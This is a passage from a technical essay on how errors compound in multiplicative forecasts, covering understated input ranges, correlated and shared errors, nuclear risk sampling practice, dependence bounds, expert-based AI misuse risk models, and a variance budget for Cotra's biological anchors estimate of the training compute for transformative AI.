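They also assume that k is the same in the tails as in the middle, which may be too generous. When Epstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for intervals at several levels of confidence, its 90% intervals contained the true answer 63% of the time, its 95% intervals 59% and its 99% intervals 64%. The corresponding values of k are about 0.54, 0.42 and 0.36. Epstein and colleagues suggest that models behave as if they use only part of the distribution they have inferred, leaving out its tails. An analyst who asks for 99% intervals to be cautious, and converts them to log spreads, would end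 up with narrower inputs than one who asks for 90% intervals.

In the model from the first table, the true 99th percentile moves further above the stated one as factors are added. It is 1.6 times the stated value with one factor, 4.3 times with nine and 7.1 times with sixteen.

In *Statistics of Past Errors as a Source of Safety Factors*, Shlyakhter treats global warming as a product of four roughly independent factors: population, energy production per person, carbon dioxide emissions per unit of energy, and warming per unit of carbon dioxide. For the last factor, he looked at the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which climate models of the time put at between 1.9 and 5.2°C. Assuming normally distributed errors, he found a small chance that this warming would exceed 5°C. When he allowed for unsuspected errors as common as those in physics, he found the same small chance that it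 would exceed 10°C.

Some of that jump comes from the formula rather than from the spread. The warming equals 1.2°C divided by one minus the sum of the climate's feedbacks, such as extra water vapour in warmer air. It doubles from 5 to 10°C when the sum rises only from 0.76 to 0.88. A model that divides by such a difference can be even more sensitive to an input range that is too narrow than a model that only multiplies.

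### Why a fixed threshold behaves differently

Analysts often care about a particular value rather than a percentile. A regulator may have a legal limit, and a forecaster may want the chance of an event before a given year. For a fixed value, the relative error in the stated probability shrinks as factors are added.

Another example is the chance that the product exceeds 100 times its median, again with true fold ranges of 10 and a k of 0.7.

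| Number of factors | Stated chance | Real chance | Real / stated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00013% | 0.05% | 385 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 0.09% | 1.4% | 16 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 5.0% | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| 25 | 3.0% | 9.4% | 3.1 | 6.4 |

With four factors, 100 times the median is 4.7 log spreads from the median using the stated spread, but 3.3 using the true one. Probability falls so steeply at that distance that the difference changes it by a factor of hundreds. With sixteen factors, the product's log spread is twice as large, so the same threshold is 2.3 stated spreads from the median, or 1.6 true ones. The outcome is no longer extreme, so getting the spread wrong changes its probability by a smaller factor. As more factors are added, the stated and true probabilities of exceeding the threshold both approach 50%, and their ratio approaches 1.

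As the ratio shrinks, the gap in percentage points grows, until it peaks at 8.5 points with about sixty factors. If exceeding the threshold would cost $1 billion, the four-factor model understates the expected loss by about $500,000 and the sixteen-factor model by about $41 million. The second error matters more for deciding how much to spend on prevention, even though the first is far larger as a ratio.

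The safety standards in *Propagation of Uncertainty* use bands, each one order of magnitude wide, for the rate of dangerous failures. Suppose the median is in the middle of a band. With one factor, the stated chance of being outside the band is 2% and the real chance is 10%. With nine factors, the stated chance is 43% and the real chance is 58%. The ratio of real to stated chance falls from about 5 to less than 1.5, but with nine factors the estimate is too uncertain to assign the system to a band.

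### When the factors have different values of k

If factor i has its own ratio kᵢ, the stated variance of the output is the sum of the terms kᵢ²σᵢ². Dividing by the true variance and taking the square root gives

k_Y = √[(k₁²σ₁² + … + k_n²σ_n²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_n²)]

The output's k_Y is the root mean square of the input ratios, weighted by the true variances, so it can't be lower than the lowest input ratio or higher than the highest. A factor whose range is too wide can offset one whose range is too narrow. For example, two equally uncertain factors with ratios of 0.5 and 1.3 give a k_Y of 0.98, although both inputs are poorly calibrated.

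*On the True Significance of the Hubble Tension* (2025), which concerns conflicting measurements of how fast the universe is expanding, also works with variances. It corrects reported errors by multiplying each variance by an inflation factor, which equals 1/k². When k is 0.7, the factor is about 2, so about half of the true variance is missing. When k is 0.5, the factor is 4, so three-quarters is missing.

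An analyst who suspects an input is too narrow usually knows only the stated spreads. If wᵢ is a factor's share of the stated variance, the formula can be rewritten as

1 / k_Y² = w₁/k₁² + w₂/k₂² + … + w_n/k_n²

For example, the amount of oil in a reservoir is the product of a constant and five uncertain factors, and PetroWiki's *Uncertainty analysis in creating production forecast*, a guide for petroleum engineers, gives an 80% interval for each factor.

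| Factor | 80% interval | Fold range | Share of stated variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of the field | 150 to 250 acres | 1.67 | 25% |
| Thickness of the oil-bearing rock | 200 to 400 feet | 2.00 | 47% |
| Porosity of the rock | 15 to 25% | 1.67 | 25% |
| Part of the pore space that holds oil | 65 to 75% | 1.15 | 2% |
| Shrinkage of the oil at the surface (a divisor) | 1.05 to 1.15 | 1.10 | 1% |

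If these inputs are independent and roughly lognormal, the 80% interval for the oil has a fold range of 2.8. The lognormal assumption is good enough here because, in PetroWiki's simulations of the model, lognormal inputs gave results within 13% of those from truncated normal inputs.

First suppose the interval for shrinkage is only half as wide as it should be on the log scale, so its k is 0.5 and the true fold range is 1.20. Then 1/k_Y² is 0.992 + 0.008/0.25, or 1.024, and k_Y is 0.99. The coverage of the output's 80% interval falls to 79.5%, which is too small a drop to notice.

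Suppose instead that the range for shrinkage is accurate and the range for rock thickness has a k of 0.5, so the true fold range for thickness is 4. Then 1/k_Y² is 0.534 + 0.466/0.25, or 2.40, and k_Y is 0.65. The output's 80% interval contains the true value 59% of the time, and the true fold range for the oil is 4.8, compared with the stated 2.8. Only this second mistake matters to the forecast, although both are equally bad as judgements about a single input.

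A minor factor can still make the output too narrow if its own range is far too narrow. For shrinkage to narrow the output as much as thickness did, its true fold range would have to be 3.3 instead of 1.10, which means a k of 0.08. An engineer can probably rule that out for a well-understood property of oil, but it is harder to rule out for a quantity that nobody has measured.

Several minor factors can also add up to a major one. PetroWiki warns that relative permeability, which describes how oil and water flow past each other in rock, is often a dominant uncertainty, but if engineers split it into its component numbers, each may look insignificant. Suppose nine factors each have 10% of the stated variance, and correctly stated factors have the remaining 10%. If one of the nine has a k of 0.5, the output's 90% interval has 85% coverage. If all nine do, coverage is 61%, which testing inputs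 one at a time would not reveal.

### Point estimates and uneven errors

A point estimate has a stated spread of zero, so its kᵢ is 0. If it is the only faulty input and its share of the true variance is v, the formula reduces to

k_Y = √(1 − v)

Replacing a factor's range with a point estimate lowers the coverage of the output's 90% interval only to 88% if the factor contributes 10% of the output's true variance. Coverage falls to 76% if the factor contributes 50% of the variance, to 59% if it contributes 75%, and to 40% if it contributes 90%. In the oil example, replacing the range for shrinkage with a single number barely changes the coverage of the 80% interval, but doing the same for thickness lowers it to 65%, assuming the published ranges are right.

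The version of the formula that uses stated shares does not work here, because a point estimate's stated share and k are both zero, and zero divided by zero is undefined. No analysis of the model's own output can show how much a point estimate matters, so someone has to supply a range from outside the model.

Leaving out a source of uncertainty has the same effect as giving it a point estimate. According to PetroWiki, engineers usually set aside operational problems at first to keep the analysis manageable. It cites a review of North Sea fields in which 52% failed to reach their forecast peak production, but 87% started production late. A forecast with excellent ranges for the rock properties but none for the start date could still be badly wrong about how much oil a field will produce by a given year.

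So far each kᵢ has been a fixed number, but in practice an analyst doesn't know which inputs are too narrow. Taleb and Cirillo (2019), in *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails*, show that random errors in a standard deviation make extreme outcomes more likely even when those errors are as often too high as too low. They start with a normal distribution and apply five successive errors of 10% to its standard deviation, each equally likely to go either way. The variance rises by only 5%. The chance of exceeding three of the original standard deviations becomes 2.7 times as high, though, and the chance of exceeding five becomes 146 times as high. (The captions of the paper's two tables of ratios appear to be the wrong way round. These figures are the ones its formula gives for errors of 10%.)

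Adding independent factors averages out such errors. Suppose that all the stated spreads are equal, and that each is equally likely to be correct (k = 1) or half as wide as it should be (k = 0.5). With one factor, the output's 90% interval contains the true value 74% of the time. This falls to 72% with two factors and approaches 70% with very many, because the badly understated factors contribute most of the true variance. The errors therefore compound, but only weakly, and the effect soon levels off. The stated chances of extreme outcomes, however, become more accurate as factors are added. An outcome with a stated chance of one in a million has a real chance of about 1 in 230 with one factor and 1 in 760 with very many. This averaging works only if the factors' errors are independent.

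## Errors shared between factors

If two factors' errors tend to go the same way, the term 2d₁d₂ in the squared error of the product no longer averages zero. The correlation, ρ, measures how closely the errors go together. It is 0 for independent errors, 1 if they always rise and fall together in a fixed proportion, and −1 if one always rises as the other falls. The average of d₁d₂ is ρσ₁σ₂, so for two factors

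σ_Y² = σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂

A product of n factors has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair adds a term like the last one. If every factor has the same true log spread σ and every pair has the same correlation, the true log spread of the product is

σ_Y = σ√n × √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

An analyst who enters kσ for each factor and assumes independence gets kσ√n. The output's understatement ratio is therefore

k_Y = k / √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

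Unlike in the case of independent errors, this ratio depends on n, so coverage falls as factors are added. The table gives the coverage of the output's 90% interval. If ρ were 0, coverage would be 90% for k = 1 and 75% for k = 0.7 in every row.

| Number of factors | k = 1, ρ = 0.1 | k = 1, ρ = 0.3 | k = 0.7, ρ = 0.1 | k = 0.7, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 87% | 81% | 71% | 64% |
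| 6 | 82% | 70% | 65% | 53% |
| 12 | 74% | 57% | 57% | 42% |
| 24 | 63% | 44% | 47% | 32% |

In the columns for k = 1, each input interval is calibrated, so all the lost coverage comes from treating correlated errors as independent. With ρ = 0.3, the product of six calibrated factors has 70% coverage, which is lower than the coverage for any number of independent factors with k = 0.7.

A ρ of 0.3 requires little overlap. It arises if 30% of each factor's error variance comes from a source common to all the factors and 70% from sources specific to that factor. The separate errors partly cancel, so they add only n × 0.7σ² to the output's variance. The common error has the same sign in every factor, so it adds n² × 0.3σ². With twelve factors, the common source accounts for 84% of the output's variance, although it accounts for only 30% of each input's.

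The effect is large on the ordinary scale. If twelve factors have true fold ranges of 10, with k = 0.7 and ρ = 0.3, the model's fold range for the product is about 270, while the true range is about 15 million. If the errors were independent, the true range would be about 2,900.

Even so, if ten factors each have a k of 0.8, the output keeps 42% of its proper log spread when ρ is 0.3, and 25% when the errors are perfectly correlated. Both figures are well above the 11% that results from multiplying the ten values of k together.

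If an analyst knows ρ and enters it in the simulation, the model's log spread grows with n in the same way as the true log spread, and k_Y returns to k. The extra loss of coverage comes from omitting the correlation, so a model with strongly correlated inputs can still be calibrated.

Adding factors also doesn't lower coverage further if the new factors share no errors with the existing ones. Twelve factors in four unrelated groups of three, with a ρ of 0.3 inside each group, have the same coverage as three factors in the table. When the spreads are equal, the correlations affect coverage only through their average over all pairs, and most pairs in this example are uncorrelated.

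Correlation between factors affects the output's spread less when one factor is much more uncertain than the others. For three factors with log spreads of 2, 0.5 and 0.5, a correlation of 0.3 between each pair widens the output's log spread by 14%, compared with 26% for three equally uncertain factors.

### A bias common to every factor

The calculations so far assume that the shared error is as likely to push the product up as down. A bias always pushes it the same way. If every stated median is too low by b on the log scale, the median of the product is too low by nb, while the stated log spread grows only as √n. Measured in stated log spreads, the output's bias is

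b√n / (kσ)

and it grows without limit as factors are added. If the factors' remaining errors are independent, then

coverage = Φ(1.645k − b√n/σ) − Φ(−1.645k − b√n/σ)

In the next table, the factors again have true fold ranges of 10, and each true median is 1.25 times the stated one.

| Number of factors | True median / stated median | Stated 95th percentile / stated median (k = 0.7) | Coverage, k = 1 | Coverage, k = 0.7 |
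|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.2 | 88% | 73% |
| 4 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 83% | 66% |
| 9 | 7.5 | 11 | 75% | 56% |
| 16 | 36 | 25 | 64% | 44% |

A 25% error in a single factor's median is hardly noticeable next to a tenfold range. When k is 0.7, the true median of the product first rises above the top of the stated 90% interval at fourteen factors, and it is also above it in the row for sixteen.

Widening the input ranges to compensate for a bias makes the output much less precise. With sixteen factors, the analyst would have to make each input's log spread 55% larger than its true value to restore 90% coverage, which would increase the product's fold range from 10,000 to about 1.6 million. Raising each median by 25% would correct the bias without widening any range.

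The effect of a shared bias also depends on where the factors are in the formula. If an analyst overestimates everything by the same percentage, an error in a numerator cancels one in a denominator. A bias towards a particular conclusion doesn't cancel, because it pushes numerators and denominators in opposite directions.

### Where shared errors come from

An analyst's general outlook can affect every judgement in a model. Someone who expects advanced AI soon may choose a low training-compute requirement, fast progress in algorithms and rapidly growing budgets. Each choice may be defensible, but if the outlook is wrong, all three are likely to make the forecast date too early.

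Several inputs may also be estimated from the same dataset. If one survey of computer prices supplies both the current price of computation and its rate of decline, a flaw in the survey can distort both, though not necessarily in the same direction. Some of the inputs to Cotra's compute requirement are linked too.

Several growth rates can depend on the same trend. Better algorithms, cheaper computing and greater spending all depend partly on investment in AI, so a fall in investment could slow all three. Suppose the gain from each over a decade has a standard deviation of 1 order of magnitude (OOM). The standard deviation of their product is then 1.7 OOM if the errors are independent and 2.4 OOM if each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5. When a model applies one uncertain growth rate to many years, the errors for those years are perfectly correlated.

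Analysts often assume independence without deciding to. *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do* (Ferson, 1996) pointed out that independence was the default in most simulation packages of the time, and that many analysts routinely assumed it for all their variables, often without saying so.

Social Ecology BOKU's *Parametrisation of uncertainty values in the MISO2 model* documents a model that estimates stocks of materials by country and year. When the modellers varied each input independently, overestimates in one year offset underestimates in the next. The resulting uncertainty of the stocks was too low to reflect the true uncertainty in the model, so the modellers did not use the simulation for their final results.

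The stocks build up over time, so this example involves adding as well as multiplying, but independent errors partly cancel in the same way. If 25 equal yearly amounts each have an independent error of 20%, their total has an error of 4%. If the error is the same every year, the total is also off by 20%.

The MISO2 team also tried a version in which all input errors raised the stocks, or all lowered them. They dropped it because the results were hard to interpret and some were inconsistent. For example, imports no longer matched exports. Forcing all the errors in one direction overcorrects, because it treats all the uncertainty as shared when only some of it is.

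### Sampling components together in nuclear risk

Nuclear risk analysts have known about this problem since at least 1981, when Apostolakis and Kaplan published "Pitfalls in risk calculations". They argued that if analysts estimate several components' failure rates from the same data, a simulation has to sample those rates together.

Suppose an accident requires two identical pumps to fail. Engineers know the failure probability of such pumps only roughly, from the combined record of all similar pumps. The two pumps may fail independently, with a breakdown in one having no effect on the other. But if the estimated probability is too low for one pump, it is too low by the same factor for the other, because engineers use the same estimate for both. Nuclear analysts call this a state-of-knowledge correlation because it comes from the engineers' knowledge rather than the machinery.

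EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), a guide from the electric power industry's research institute, advises analysts to draw one failure rate in each run of the simulation and use it for every component in the group. If the failure probability q is lognormal with log spread σ, the chance that two pumps in the group both fail is q², which has a log spread of 2σ. Drawing q separately for each pump would give a log spread of only 1.4σ.

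Separate draws also make the average risk too low. They give the square of the mean of q, but the true average is the mean of q², which is larger by a factor of exp(σ²). For an accident that needs three pumps to fail, the factor is exp(3σ²).

| Error factor of the failure probability | True mean / mean from separate draws, two pumps | The same, three pumps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 360 |

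The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns in its guidance that ignoring the correlation understates both the mean risk and the uncertainty around it. Analysts also keep their models manageable by discarding combinations of failures that look too rare to matter, and if they calculate the frequencies without the correlation, they may discard some that are important.

The effect on a whole plant is often small. EPRI reports that it raised the estimated frequency of damage to the reactor core by less than 10% in several sample models. That frequency is a sum over many combinations of failures, and in most of them the components don't share data. For pairs of correlated failures with an error factor of 3, the increase stays below 10% if they contribute less than about 18% of the total risk. With an error factor of 10, the limit is about 2%. However, the effect can be significant for particular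 accidents, such as those in which several valves rupture together.

A forecast that multiplies all its factors into a single number has no unaffected combinations to dilute the error, so the small effect on plant totals gives little reason to expect a small effect in compute-based AI models. The remedy EPRI describes carries over, at least in principle. As engineers collect separate data for pumps in different systems, fewer components depend on the same estimate and the correlation has less effect.

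### When correlation narrows the product

When the errors in two factors are negatively correlated, their product is less uncertain than it would be if the errors were independent. Suppose an analyst knows exactly how much a company spent on chips and estimates the number of chips by dividing the spending by a guessed price. If the guess is twice the true price, the estimated number is half the true number, and multiplying the two still gives the correct spending. If the price has a fold range of 4, so does the number. A simulation that draws the price and the number independently would give the spending a fold range of about 7, even though the spending is known exactly.

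Ferson describes a similar error in calculations that work backwards. Suppose A × B = C, where A and B are independent and the analyst knows the distributions of A and C but not that of B. In his example, A has a log spread of about 0.10 and C of about 0.20. Dividing C by A as if they were independent gives B a log spread of 0.22. The correct value is 0.17, because C depends on A, so the two tend to be high together. Multiplying the wrong B by A then gives C a log spread of 0.24 instead of 0.20, so here the false assumption of independence makes the output too wide.

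Negative correlation between errors can also hide narrow inputs. If two equally uncertain factors have a k of 0.7 and a ρ of −0.5, their product's 90% interval has almost exactly 90% coverage. This effect is limited in a long product, because among any three strongly related errors, at least two must go the same way. For n equally uncertain factors, the average correlation can't be lower than −1/(n − 1), which is −0.09 for twelve factors, though it can be as high as 1.

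In a quotient the signs reverse:

σ_Y² = σ_X² + σ_Z² − 2ρσ_Xσ_Z

In the earlier waiting-time example, independent errors gave a 90% interval of roughly 4.5 to 32 years. If ρ is 0.5, so that larger gaps tend to go with faster growth, the interval narrows to 6 to 24 years. If ρ is −0.5, it widens to about 3.6 to 40 years. An analyst's general outlook would produce a negative correlation, since someone too optimistic about AI would choose too small a gap and too fast a growth rate.

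### Bounds for an unknown dependence

These formulas all require a value for ρ, and analysts often have no data to estimate it with. Ferson argues that an analyst who doesn't know how two quantities depend on each other should calculate the range of possible answers instead of assuming independence for convenience.

In one of Ferson's problems, A is lognormal with a median of 2 and a standard deviation of 10% of its mean, and B is lognormal with a median of 5 and a standard deviation of 20% of its mean. The question is how often A × B exceeds 14. A simulation with independent draws gives 6.5%. The answer is about twice as high if A and B rise and fall together, and almost zero if one falls whenever the other rises. Ferson finds that the answer could be anything from 0 to 25% if every form of dependence is allowed.

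The upper bound is well above the figure for perfect correlation because perfect correlation pairs the highest values of A with the highest values of B, which puts many products far above 14. If very high values of A instead go with moderately high values of B, and vice versa, more products end up just above 14. Trying every correlation from −1 to 1 would miss this possibility. Ferson's warning also applies to the coverage figures above. The formula for the log spread needs only the correlations, but the coverage figures also depend on the assumption that the errors are jointly normal.

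Ferson's simplest problem leaves out even more. A is between 0.2 and 0.4, B is between 0.3 and 0.5, and nothing else is known about either. He put the question to an e-mail list for risk analysts and got 55 replies. About two-thirds multiplied the ends:

[0.2, 0.4] × [0.3, 0.5] = [0.06, 0.2]

Almost a third preferred a probabilistic method, usually a simulation with independent uniform distributions, which gives a 90% interval of about 0.08 to 0.17. Ferson objects that nothing in the problem justifies putting most of the probability in the middle. The true value could be 0.2 every time. The problem is mainly about inputs whose distributions are unknown, but multiplying the endpoints of the ranges also gives an answer that holds for any dependence between A and B.

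This conclusion depends on what a probability is. Ferson treats it as the frequency of an event, because he thinks decisions about public health should not rest on an analyst's beliefs. He acknowledges that most theorists treat it as a degree of belief. On their view, an analyst may assign uniform, independent distributions if they match the analyst's beliefs. Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive concern a single event and are hard to interpret as frequencies, so Ferson's case for abandoning a single distribution is weaker there. But even on the degree-of-belief view, an analyst who assumes independence is claiming that learning of a large error in one factor would not change their opinion of the others.

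Bounds also become uninformative in long products. For example, an analyst can guarantee 90% coverage for a product of twelve factors by multiplying together the lower ends of their 99.2% intervals, and then the upper ends. If each factor's 90% interval has a fold range of 10, the resulting range for the product spans 19 OOM. The product's 90% interval would span 3.5 OOM if the errors were independent and about 7 OOM if ρ were 0.3. Even a rough estimate of the correlation is therefore more useful than a bound that holds for any correlation.

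### Drawing every factor from one expert

When several experts estimate the same factors, their disagreements provide some evidence about shared errors. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses this evidence to estimate the harm that people could do with AI. Its model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. Each run of the simulation selects one expert at random, with each equally likely, and draws every factor from that expert's distributions. The output is a mixture of the results that each expert's estimates imply.

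The alternative is to pick an expert separately for each factor, which narrows the product because high and low medians partly cancel. Suppose two experts estimate four factors. For every factor, one expert's median is twice some middle value, the other's is half of it, and each expert's σ is a factor of 2. If the computer picks an expert separately for each factor, one σ for the product is a factor of about 7. If it draws all four factors from the same expert, one σ is a factor of about 22. The correlation formula also gives about 22 with a ρ of 0.5, because half of each factor's variance comes from the difference between the experts.

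Drawing both estimates from the same expert also preserves negative correlation. If the expert who expects the most attackers also expects the lowest success rate, the product is less uncertain than it would be if the simulation chose an expert separately for each estimate.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to a ransomware scenario with ten factors and nine cybersecurity experts. The experts disagreed much more about the quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about the probabilities. The choice of sampling method therefore matters most for the quantities, where consistently high and consistently low experts can differ most.

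Some of the dependence between factors has causes that the modellers can identify, such as an attacker's skill, which affects several steps of an attack. The method lets them add such a cause as a separate input. The simulation then draws the skill first and uses it to draw the chance of success at each step. In the cybersecurity models, an AI system's score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) plays a similar role, because many of the factors depend on it.

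Murray, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their method still omits the link between the number of attackers and the chance of success, though more people would presumably try an attack that usually works. This correlation is positive, so omitting it makes the range of estimated risk too narrow and its mean too low.

Drawing one expert at a time also can't reveal an error that all the experts share. The nine experts discussed their first estimates before giving their final ones, which may have corrected some mistakes but may also have led them to agree on others. The problem is probably worse for simulated experts. To cover more scenarios, the cybersecurity study had one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, make estimates in the roles of five specialists. Its estimates were less uncertain than the human experts', and any error from the model itself can affect all five roles.

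## The compute requirement in the biological anchors report

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI) model with the algorithms of 2020. By transformative she means, roughly, able to speed up economic growth tenfold. She uses six approaches, each anchored to some biological quantity, and for four of them the estimate is a single product:

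training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the computation the trained model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much material as a person does in one second (three or four words, for a reader). Its distribution centres on 10¹⁶ FLOP.
- H is the effective horizon length. It measures how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse.
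- P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. In three of the four approaches, which Cotra calls the neural network hypotheses, its distribution centres on about 3 × 10¹⁴. The fourth, the genome anchor, uses a much smaller number.
- K and α describe how the need for data grows with the size of the model. Training takes K × P^α data points, each one horizon long. The central values are 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α.

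Cotra applies the formula to a model that could learn a new video game as quickly as a person. She assumes 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, 3 billion parameters and a horizon of one hour. The model then needs 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8, or about 65 billion, data points of 3,600 seconds each, which comes to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the price she assumes, this would cost about $200 million. (Her printed calculation has 10¹¹ in place of the parameter count, but the answer is the one for 3 billion.)

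### Where the input distributions come from

The distribution for F starts from an estimate of the human brain's computation. An investigation for Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra worked, used four methods and consultations with more than 30 experts to estimate how many FLOP per second would match the brain's abilities. Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She adds 1 OOM to allow for how sophisticated the architectures of 2020 seemed compared with the brain.

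In the neural network hypotheses, Cotra calculates P from F. Typical neural networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and she expects a transformative model to do this 0.1 to 10 times per second. She stacks the ranges as described earlier, multiplying the two low ends together and the two high ends together, to get 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. If the two ranges were independent 90% intervals, the 90% interval for their product would span 2.8 OOM instead of 4.

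She expects the higher ratios to be more likely because researchers would prefer models with fewer parameters. For simplicity, she then gives P the same distribution as F, shifted down by 1.5 OOM. This replaces the range of ratios with a point estimate of about 30.

For H, Cotra considers everything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. She divides this span, "somewhat arbitrarily", into three classes and treats each as a separate hypothesis:

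| Horizon class | Range of H | Median of H |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours |
| Long | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year |

Inside each class H is log-uniform over 3 OOM, so its log spread is 3/3.46, or 0.87 OOM. (Part 3 of the report prints 8.8 hours as the lower end of the long class. That looks like a slip, since it would make the class 4.5 OOM wide and put its median at about two months.)

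One of Cotra's examples suggests that 3 OOM may be narrow. A transformative model would probably learn some skills over seconds and others over years. In the example, a fraction q of the training data goes to the skills with the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on. The effective horizon is about 4.4 years if q is 0.2 and 15 minutes if q is 0.8, a difference of more than 5 OOM. It's hard to see what evidence in 2020 could have settled which value of q was right.

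The central values of the inputs don't exactly reproduce Cotra's medians. For the short class, their product is about 2 × 10³², whereas she gives a median of about 10³¹. Some of the gap may come from skewed input distributions, because the median of a product equals the product of the medians only if the logarithms are symmetrical. Some must come from rounding, because the three classes differ only in H and their medians should therefore be 3 OOM apart, but the reported medians (10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁸) are 3.5 OOM apart.

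### A variance budget for one horizon class

Taking logarithms of the formula gives

log FLOP = log F + log H + log K + α × log P

P's effect on the output's spread depends on whether the forecast samples P separately from F. Cotra describes the two as correlated. She writes that F affects the requirement twice, because it also helps determine how many seconds of training the AI model needs, and that changing F by 1 OOM changes the training FLOP by about 2 OOM. If P is always F divided by 30, then log P is log F − 1.5, and log F has a coefficient of 1 + α, or 1.8 at the central value of α.

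An error in α is multiplied by log P, which is about 14.5. If α is 0.9 instead of 0.8, the requirement rises by 1.45 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 28.

Part 3 doesn't restate the spreads of F, K and α, which Cotra set earlier, so the budget below uses assumed round figures rather than hers. The figure for F has some basis in Part 3, where she mentions an uncertainty of about 3 OOM either way in the size of a transformative model relative to the brain. Read as a 90% interval, this is a log spread of 1.8 OOM. Adding 1 OOM in quadrature for the brain's own FLOP per second gives about 2. The figures for K and α are guesses.

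| Input | Log spread of the input | Multiplier | Contribution to the output (OOM) | Share of variance | Coverage if this spread alone should be twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, including its effect through P | 2 OOM | 1.8 | 3.6 | 77% | 63% |
| α | 0.1 (standard deviation) | 14.5 | 1.45 | 13% | 84% |
| K | 1 OOM | 1 | 1.0 | 6% | 87% |
| H, within one class | 0.87 OOM | 1 | 0.87 | 4% | 88% |
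| Training FLOP | | | 4.1 | 100% | |

The base-10 logarithm of the output has a standard deviation of 4.1, so if that logarithm is roughly normally distributed, the output's 90% interval spans about 13.5 orders of magnitude. For the short class, whose median is 10³¹ FLOP, the interval runs from about 2 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10³⁷ FLOP.

If the simulation drew P independently of F, which is the same mistake as drawing separate failure rates for two identical pumps, the two would contribute 2 and 1.6 OOM and their errors would partly cancel. The output's log spread would be 3.2 OOM instead of 4.1, and its 90% interval would contain the true value only 80% of the time, even if every input's range were correct.

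An adjustment Cotra makes to her distributions gives a rough check on these totals. She thinks it unlikely that a transformative model could be trained with about as much compute as the largest runs of 2019, because some company would probably have trained one already. She therefore removes all the probability below 10²³ FLOP, none above 10²⁷, and a sliding share in between. The short class loses about 10% of its probability this way. A normal distribution centred on 10³¹ FLOP would lose that much if its log spread were about 4.5 OOM. It would lose 8% with the budget's log spread of 4.1 OOM, and 4% with the log spread from the version with separate draws. The check is sensitive to the median (at 10³² FLOP the log spread would have to be 5.3 OOM), but it fits the larger total better.

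H has the smallest share of the output's variance, even though Cotra calls it her biggest source of uncertainty, because dividing H into classes moves most of that uncertainty out of the product and into the weights she gives the classes. Combining the three classes using her weights gives H a log spread of about 2.3 OOM, more than the 2 assumed for F. H's share of the variance is then 26%, while F, which enters the product twice, still has 60%.

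Using a point estimate for the ratio of F to P has little effect on the width of the output. If the ratio's two components are treated as independent 90% intervals, its log spread is 0.86 OOM, or 0.69 OOM in the output after scaling by α. Adding this to the budget widens the total by only 1 or 2%. A change in architecture could still shift the centre of the output. Cotra mentions mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each input. If the ratio were 100 times lower, P would be 2 OOM higher and the requirement 1.6 OOM higher.

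### How much the exponent matters

The multiplier of 14.5 for α assumes that errors in K and α are independent, but researchers estimate both by fitting a curve to existing models. A fitted curve has to pass near the data, so if its exponent is too high, its constant is probably too low, and the two errors cancel at the size of the existing models. The effect of an error in α then depends on how far the forecast extrapolates beyond those models. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had about 1.5 billion parameters, and 3 × 10¹⁴ is 5.3 OOM larger. If the fit were centred on models of GPT-2's size, the multiplier for α would be 5.3 instead of 14.5. A standard deviation of 0.1 in α would then contribute 0.53 OOM, and the output's log spread would fall from 4.1 to 3.9.

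Later measurements suggest that a standard deviation of 0.1 may be too narrow. According to *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, the exponents in the scaling literature often differ widely, and many are probably wrong even though world-class teams ran the experiments. The essay describes Chinchilla, a study of language models by the AI company DeepMind, as the most careful measurement at scale for language. Chinchilla gave an exponent of 1, two of the assumed standard deviations above Cotra's central value. With K fixed, raising α from 0.8 to 1 multiplies the requirement by about 800. If the curve has to pass through models the size of GPT-2, the same change multiplies the requirement by about 12.

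K may be harder to estimate than α for a transformative model, which would probably learn partly by trial and error. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* discusses experiments in which models learned by acting in simulated environments. The exponent was similar to the one for other kinds of training, but the constant varied a lot between environments. Even so, understating the range for K has a limited effect on the output. K's true log spread would have to be about 4 OOM, instead of the 1 OOM in the budget, before the coverage of the output's 90% interval fell to about 75%.

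The formula also omits the compute needed to run the environment in which the model learns, as Cotra acknowledges in a passage quoted in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*. She expects this to be much less than the compute needed to run the model itself, in which case the omission is harmless. But the omission can only make the estimated requirement too low, so if she is wrong, the distribution will be too low as well as too narrow.

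### Cutting every input spread

Suppose the spreads in the budget are correct, but an overconfident analyst enters only 70% or 50% of each. The next table shows the effect on the output when P follows F and when the analyst also mistakenly draws them separately.

| Spread entered for every input | Log spread, P follows F | 90% interval spans | Coverage | Log spread, P drawn separately | Coverage |
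|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.1 OOM | 13.5 OOM | 90% | 3.2 OOM | 80% |
| 30% too small | 2.9 OOM | 9.4 OOM | 75% | 2.3 OOM | 64% |
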